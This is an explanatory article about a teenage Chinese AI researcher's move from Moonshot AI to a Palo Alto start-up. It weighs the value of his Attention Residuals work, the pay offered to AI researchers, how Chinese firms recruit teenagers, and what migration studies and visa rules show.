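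AI tutors also shorten the training. 投资界's *17岁，年薪700万* (2026) reports that Chen found it too slow to work through decade-old video courses in order, and that he called AI the best teacher of this era. With a chatbot's help, a student can go straight to current papers. Chen's speed is a poor guide to how long others would need, because he also had advice from working researchers, and many teenagers who use the same chatbots don't have research jobs.

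Knowing the standard methods becomes less valuable if tutors help everyone learn them. ChinaTechNews' *China's AI Talent Race* (2026), a summary of CNA's *From summer camps to big salaries* (2026), cites Wang, an analyst at the Eurasia Group, who contrasts researchers of exceptional mathematical and algorithmic ability with recent graduates who know established models. The market values the first group far more. A company that hires a teenager usually hopes the teenager has that kind of ability.

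Chen isn't the only case. Gabriel Petersson, a researcher at OpenAI, left his Swedish high school at 17 to co-found a data start-up, according to Fortune (2026). The data company Palantir opened a fellowship for high school graduates in 2025 and, 爱范儿 reports, took 22 of more than 500 applicants. *Inside Silicon Valley's bet on a new path to landing a job* (Miller, 2026) describes the Horowitz Andreessen Academy, which is backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and offers some students an alternative to college based on "proof of work". These examples show that some employers have dropped the degree requirement, but not that people without degrees do as well on average, because journalists seldom profile the ones who failed.

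### What a 20% saving is worth

Money is the other reason. Suppose a company plans a training run that would cost $100 million, and a researcher finds a change with a compute advantage of 1.25, the figure Moonshot reported for Attention Residuals. The company can reach the same loss for less:

$$\$100 \text{ million} \times \left(1 - \frac{1}{1.25}\right) = \$20 \text{ million}$$

The $20 million saved would pay 20 people $1 million each for a year. The company could instead spend the full $100 million and get a model that would otherwise have cost $125 million.

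The real saving is probably smaller. If the change makes training take 4% longer, the upper limit Moonshot gives for Block AttnRes, the saving falls to $16.8 million. With the 9% loss of speed that TeleAI's researchers measured, it falls to about $12 million. The 1.25 figure also comes from models far smaller than one that would cost $100 million to train. Many training runs cost less than that. At $3 per GPU-hour, one successful run the size of Kimi K3 would cost around $20 million, so a 20% saving would be worth $4 million.

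The whole saving can't be credited to one employee either, since *Attention Residuals* has 36 authors. An employer also has to set a salary before knowing whether the new hire will find anything. If it sees a one-in-ten chance that a hire will contribute a third of such an improvement, the expected saving on one $100 million run is about $0.7 million, less than a $1 million salary. On five such runs, it is about $3.3 million. High pay for an unproven researcher therefore makes most sense at companies that train large models often.

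The largest limit on the value of Chen's AttnRes work to a new employer is that Moonshot published the method. Discovery Loop, or any other company, could use AttnRes without employing him, and Moonshot's rivals could get the same saving a few months after Moonshot did. An employer who hires Chen now is paying for his next ideas and for practical knowledge that a paper leaves out. That knowledge has some value, since Luo and colleagues got poor results from their own versions of AttnRes, but it will lose value as other teams gain experience with the method.

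Publishing has a drawback for the employer too, because a well-received paper shows competitors whom to recruit. Moonshot might have prevented competitors from noticing Chen by keeping the paper secret, but it would then have had more trouble attracting researchers who want public credit for their work.

### The five offers

On 11 October, four days before Chen announced his departure, the investor Deedy Das posted about a 17-year-old he had met. Das wrote that the student knew little English at 14, taught himself AI with language models, interned for a year at a top AI company and then moved overseas to attend a top-ten American university. He left after two weeks and had five job offers from frontier AI laboratories in San Francisco, each worth about $1 million or more.

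Das didn't name him. 杨 explains that readers used the Carnegie Mellon dates on Chen's LinkedIn profile and Sholto Douglas's invitation to infer that Das meant Chen. He closely matches the description, since Carnegie Mellon is usually ranked among the top ten American universities in computer science but not overall. 投资界 adds that Douglas mentioned meeting Chen the week before, so Chen knew people at one such laboratory around the time Das was writing.

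Chen has not publicly confirmed that he was the student or that he had five offers. His one-word denial on 16 October concerned only Anthropic, and his 3 December post was about his new job and colleagues, according to 观察者网. 杨 calls the identification an inference in one paragraph, but in the next names Chen as the person Das asked about the unfinished degree. Chen probably was the student. The amounts offered are less certain, because nobody has published an offer letter and Das may have only repeated what the student told him.

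The sum also changed as the story spread. 爱范儿 put each offer at more than $10 million, ten times the $1 million in the other accounts. This is probably a currency mistake, because $1 million is about seven million yuan, which Chinese writers might round up to ten million. 爱范儿's translation of the student's post also looks unreliable, because it has him say that the atmosphere in San Francisco felt not quite right directly before he praises the people there. 投资界 kept the $1 million but called it annual pay in its headline, although an offer "worth" $1 million may include shares that the employee receives over several years.

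It is also unclear whether Discovery Loop made one of the five offers. Chen's profile lists his location as Palo Alto, while Das wrote about laboratories in San Francisco. The student told Das that he only wanted to learn and didn't care about money. If the student was Chen, he may have accepted less than the highest offer, but his pay at Discovery Loop is private.

### What other researchers earn

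Anthropic's job advertisements are better evidence of pay. 投资界 found advertised salaries of $350,000 to $850,000 a year for research posts in pre-training, the area closest to Chen's work on model design. California requires most employers to advertise the salary range but not the value of any shares, so the full package can be larger. An offer of $1 million in salary and shares would therefore be high for a beginner but plausible.

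The best-known offers are far higher. Meta reportedly agreed to pay Matt Deitke, then 24, about $250 million over four years, with up to $100 million in the first year. He had already turned down $125 million, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Whiz Kid Turned Down $125 Million From Meta*. The article also reports a package of more than $200 million for Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's AI models team.

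| Person or post | Reported pay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed 17-year-old, 2026 | Five offers of about $1 million or more | An investor's post |
| Anthropic, pre-training research, 2026 | $350,000–850,000 a year | The company's advertisements |
| New doctoral graduates from one Tsinghua group | Over 6 million yuan (about $860,000) a year | Their professor's statement |
| New master's graduates from the same group | Over 1 million yuan (about $140,000) a year | Their professor's statement |
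| Matt Deitke, Meta, 2025 | About $250 million over four years | Press reports |

Meta's offers look less strange beside its other spending. IBTimes UK puts the company's planned capital expenditure at $72 billion for one year. Pang's package is about 0.3% of that, so it could pay for itself if he made the spending slightly more productive. This is the same reasoning as in the $100 million example, on a larger scale, and it is just as uncertain how much one person can change.

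None of these figures represents ordinary pay. ChinaTechNews cites Su, an analyst at the research firm EIU, who calls the largest packages outliers. The Tsinghua figures come from one professor's group at one of China's most selective universities, and the professor had reason to mention the best results. Anthropic's pay range is the most useful comparison for Chen because it covers a type of job rather than a few famous people.

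### How Chinese companies reach teenagers

Chinese technology companies now look for talent in secondary schools, though most of their programmes teach or scout pupils rather than employ them. In 2023 Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, invited contestants from the international informatics olympiad to a challenge week as part of its Spark programme. Two of them worked on using computer vision to tell whether a camera was pointed at a real hand or a picture of one. In the summer of 2026, a pupil from Macau in his first year of high school spent three weeks with the WeChat team, interviewing users and proposing improvements to an educational app.

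Tencent also runs camps for pupils aged 13 to 18, on subjects from AI product management to quantum computing, according to *China AI industry recruits teenagers to solve AI talent shortage* (Shah, 2026). The carmaker Geely recruits high school students, trains them in AI and electric vehicle technology while they are still at school, and then offers them jobs at the starting pay of a new university graduate. Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's parent company ByteDance, co-founded a research programme that takes 30 students a year for full-time training.

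In September 2026, Moonshot opened its internships to students in any year of study and set aside seven "Wild Card" places for people who fit no standard job description. MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, no longer requires a degree but says it doesn't yet hire high school students. Chen's job at 16 was therefore unusual even among AI start-ups.

Shah links this recruitment to China's shortage of AI workers, which the consultancy McKinsey expects to reach five million by 2030. Seven places at Moonshot and 30 at Zhang's programme can do little about that, though Geely's scheme might make a difference if it grows. The search for a few exceptional people better explains the more selective programmes. Guo, an analyst at Hutong Research, told CNA that companies were widening the search because nobody knows how AI will develop or who will turn out to matter.

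Competition for university students has intensified for similar reasons. Tencent encourages students in the early years of their studies to apply for its Qingyun internships, which have no upper limit on pay. ByteDance's Seed research team offers some outstanding interns shares tied to its Doubao business. 投资界 describes a recruiter who brought flowers to the thesis defence of a student the company had already hired.

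Guo also sees early recruitment as a way to stop talented people from leaving for the United States. Chen's case is a small piece of evidence against relying on it. Moonshot hired him at 16 and gave him important work, and he thanked the company publicly, but he left within a year. Early hiring may still help retain others, but it also trains them and makes them better known to other employers.

### Schooling, pressure and publicity

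Critics worry about the many pupils who prepare for such a career and don't get one. In ChinaTalk's *The Myth of China's "AI Talent Pipeline"*, a former participant describes a middle school where more than 100 of 650 new pupils joined the coding team after a two-hour mathematics exam. Two years later, about 15 were left. Training took up to a full day a week, on top of school days that ran from 7 a.m. to 5 p.m., and later to 9 p.m. Pupils who did well in provincial contests could win a place at a top high school. Most couldn't both train and prepare for the entrance exam, and some lost both chances.

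The usual reply is that the ordinary route is also hard. Pupils already had long school days before AI companies took an interest in teenagers, and Chen himself had tired of preparing for university applications. For a pupil like him, a job doing work he enjoys may bring less pressure than competing for a university place. This reply is fair for someone who chooses freely, but weaker for a 13-year-old whose parents make the choice, or for a class in which everyone now feels obliged to publish a paper.

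Some businesses already profit from that fear. Sixth Tone reports on summer camps that charge thousands of yuan and promise to turn children into AI experts or "venture capitalists" within a week. According to the report, they often have unqualified instructors and offer little more than a photo opportunity at a technology company. The camps are unconnected to the selective programmes, but stories about teenage researchers help to sell the camps.

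爱范儿 asks who gets the opportunity at all. English, equipment, free time, family support and luck in finding a mentor all affect a pupil's chances. Supporters can answer that chatbots and public code are cheap, and that hiring based on demonstrated work gives a chance to people who didn't attend famous universities. Chen's history supports both sides. He learned a great deal from free tools, but he also attended an international school, met an experienced technology investor at a hackathon and could spend a summer in California at 16.

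Failed experiments are normal in research, but publicity may make them harder for a 17-year-old whom the press calls a genius. 中国新闻周刊 described Chen as an ordinary, curious teenager, but its headline still credited a Chinese high school student with rewriting a core architecture. Shah opens with a 13-year-old from Hangzhou who already has more than 136,000 followers online.

Leaving school early is at least partly reversible. A 17-year-old who dislikes a research job can usually apply to a university later, with better evidence of ability than most applicants have. It's harder to recover from years of lost sleep or from an education that suits only one industry. Most of these programmes are too new for anyone to know how their participants will be doing at 30.

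### Two routes through Carnegie Mellon

Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, made the opposite journey. He completed a doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon in four years and returned to China after graduating in 2019. After Kimi K3 came out, some Americans blamed immigration policy for his departure, but his former supervisor, Russ Salakhutdinov, disagreed. *Moonshot AI's Zhilin Yang had job offer from Apple, former professor says* (Combs, 2026) quotes him as writing that Yang had several opportunities with American companies, including Apple, but was determined to go home and build a start-up. Yang had told Salakhutdinov that he would regret it for the rest of his life if he didn't try.

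Salakhutdinov knew Yang well and has worked in AI at Apple and Meta, so he is a good source on the offers. He was recalling conversations from about seven years earlier, but his account fits what Yang did next. He also wrote that the immigration process can be intimidating even for star graduates, and that many of his international doctoral students stay in the United States.

Yang returned after finishing his education because he wanted to run a company, while Chen left the same university after a few weeks and took a job at someone else's company. Both had options in the other country, and neither publicly described his decision as a choice between countries. Their stages of life and ambitions could explain why they went in different directions at least as well as any change in the appeal of China or America.

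The evidence from other recent moves is also mixed. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Tencent put Yao Shunyu, a 28-year-old who had worked at OpenAI, in charge of developing its main AI models. Fortune (2025) described Stanford and Harvard graduates applying to Manycore, a Chinese design software company, and suggested that many were probably Chinese students uneasy about American immigration policy. In CNA's *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026), a *Financial Times* writer argues that more Chinese entrepreneurs now see better opportunities at home. That may well be true of founders but not of researchers who want a job.

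### What career studies show

The think tank MacroPolo tracked where researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, were working. Among those it placed in the top fifth of the field, the share working in the United States fell from 59% in 2019 to 42% in 2022, while the share in China rose from 11% to 28%.

These figures compare two groups of authors, so they don't show that the people in the 2019 group moved. To test that directly, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace took 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and checked where they were in 2025. It found 87 still at American institutions, a loss of about 2.3% a year. Because the sample is only 100 people, the true share who stayed could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 92%.

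The two results are consistent if China's growth came mainly from people who never left. A Hoover Institution study of DeepSeek supports this explanation. It used listed affiliations to trace the careers of 201 DeepSeek authors and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution. However, publication records miss people who stop publishing, and DeepSeek may prefer domestic graduates more than its competitors do.

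All three studies predate Kimi K3 and mostly cover people older than Chen, so they are better evidence of how established researchers behaved up to 2025 than of what teenagers will do now.

### Visas and travel

The main American visa for skilled workers, the H-1B, would be a poor fit for someone like Chen. It requires a bachelor's degree or its equivalent. Immigration officials normally count three years of relevant work as one year of university, so someone with no university credit would need about 12 years of experience. Congress also limits most companies to a combined total of 85,000 new H-1B visas a year, which the government distributes by lottery. In September 2025 President Trump added a $100,000 payment for many new applicants outside the country. The requirement was to last 12 months unless he extended it.

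The O-1A visa, for people of extraordinary ability in science or business, has no degree requirement and no annual limit. Applicants without a major international award have to meet at least three of eight criteria, which include important original contributions, scholarly articles, a high salary and press coverage of their work. The publicity that Chen tried to discourage could help him qualify, as could a large job offer. No report gives his immigration status, so he may have used another route.

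Chinese citizens can return to China easily because they need no visa. In October 2025, China introduced the K visa, which lets young foreign scientists and engineers come without an invitation from a Chinese employer. Applicants generally need at least a bachelor's degree from a recognised institution, or a teaching or research post at one, so a foreign teenager with Chen's education might not qualify.

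Leaving China can be harder for people in sensitive work. Chinese law lets the authorities impose travel bans on citizens for national security reasons. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The guidance was private, so outsiders can't tell exactly whom it covered, including whether it applied to junior staff. The restrictions evidently did not stop Chen from getting to California.

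### What one move can show

Chen's moves show how easily a single case can mislead. He worked in Palo Alto in the summer of 2025, joined Moonshot in Beijing that November, enrolled in Pittsburgh in August 2026 and was back in Palo Alto by December. A study that recorded his location at the end of 2025 would count him as a researcher returning to China, but the same study done a year later would count him as a loss to China.

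His move shows that an American start-up can still attract someone from one of China's strongest AI companies, even with a public offering approaching, but not how often this happens. If comparable Chinese companies employed 1,000 researchers, there would be a few famous departures whether they lost 20 people a year or 100, and newspapers would cover them in much the same way.

Detecting a trend would require choosing a group of researchers before knowing where they went. *Attention Residuals* has 36 authors, who would make a small but convenient group. If Chen were the only one working in the United States a year after publication, he would be about 3% of the group, and the other 35 would deserve as much attention as he has had.
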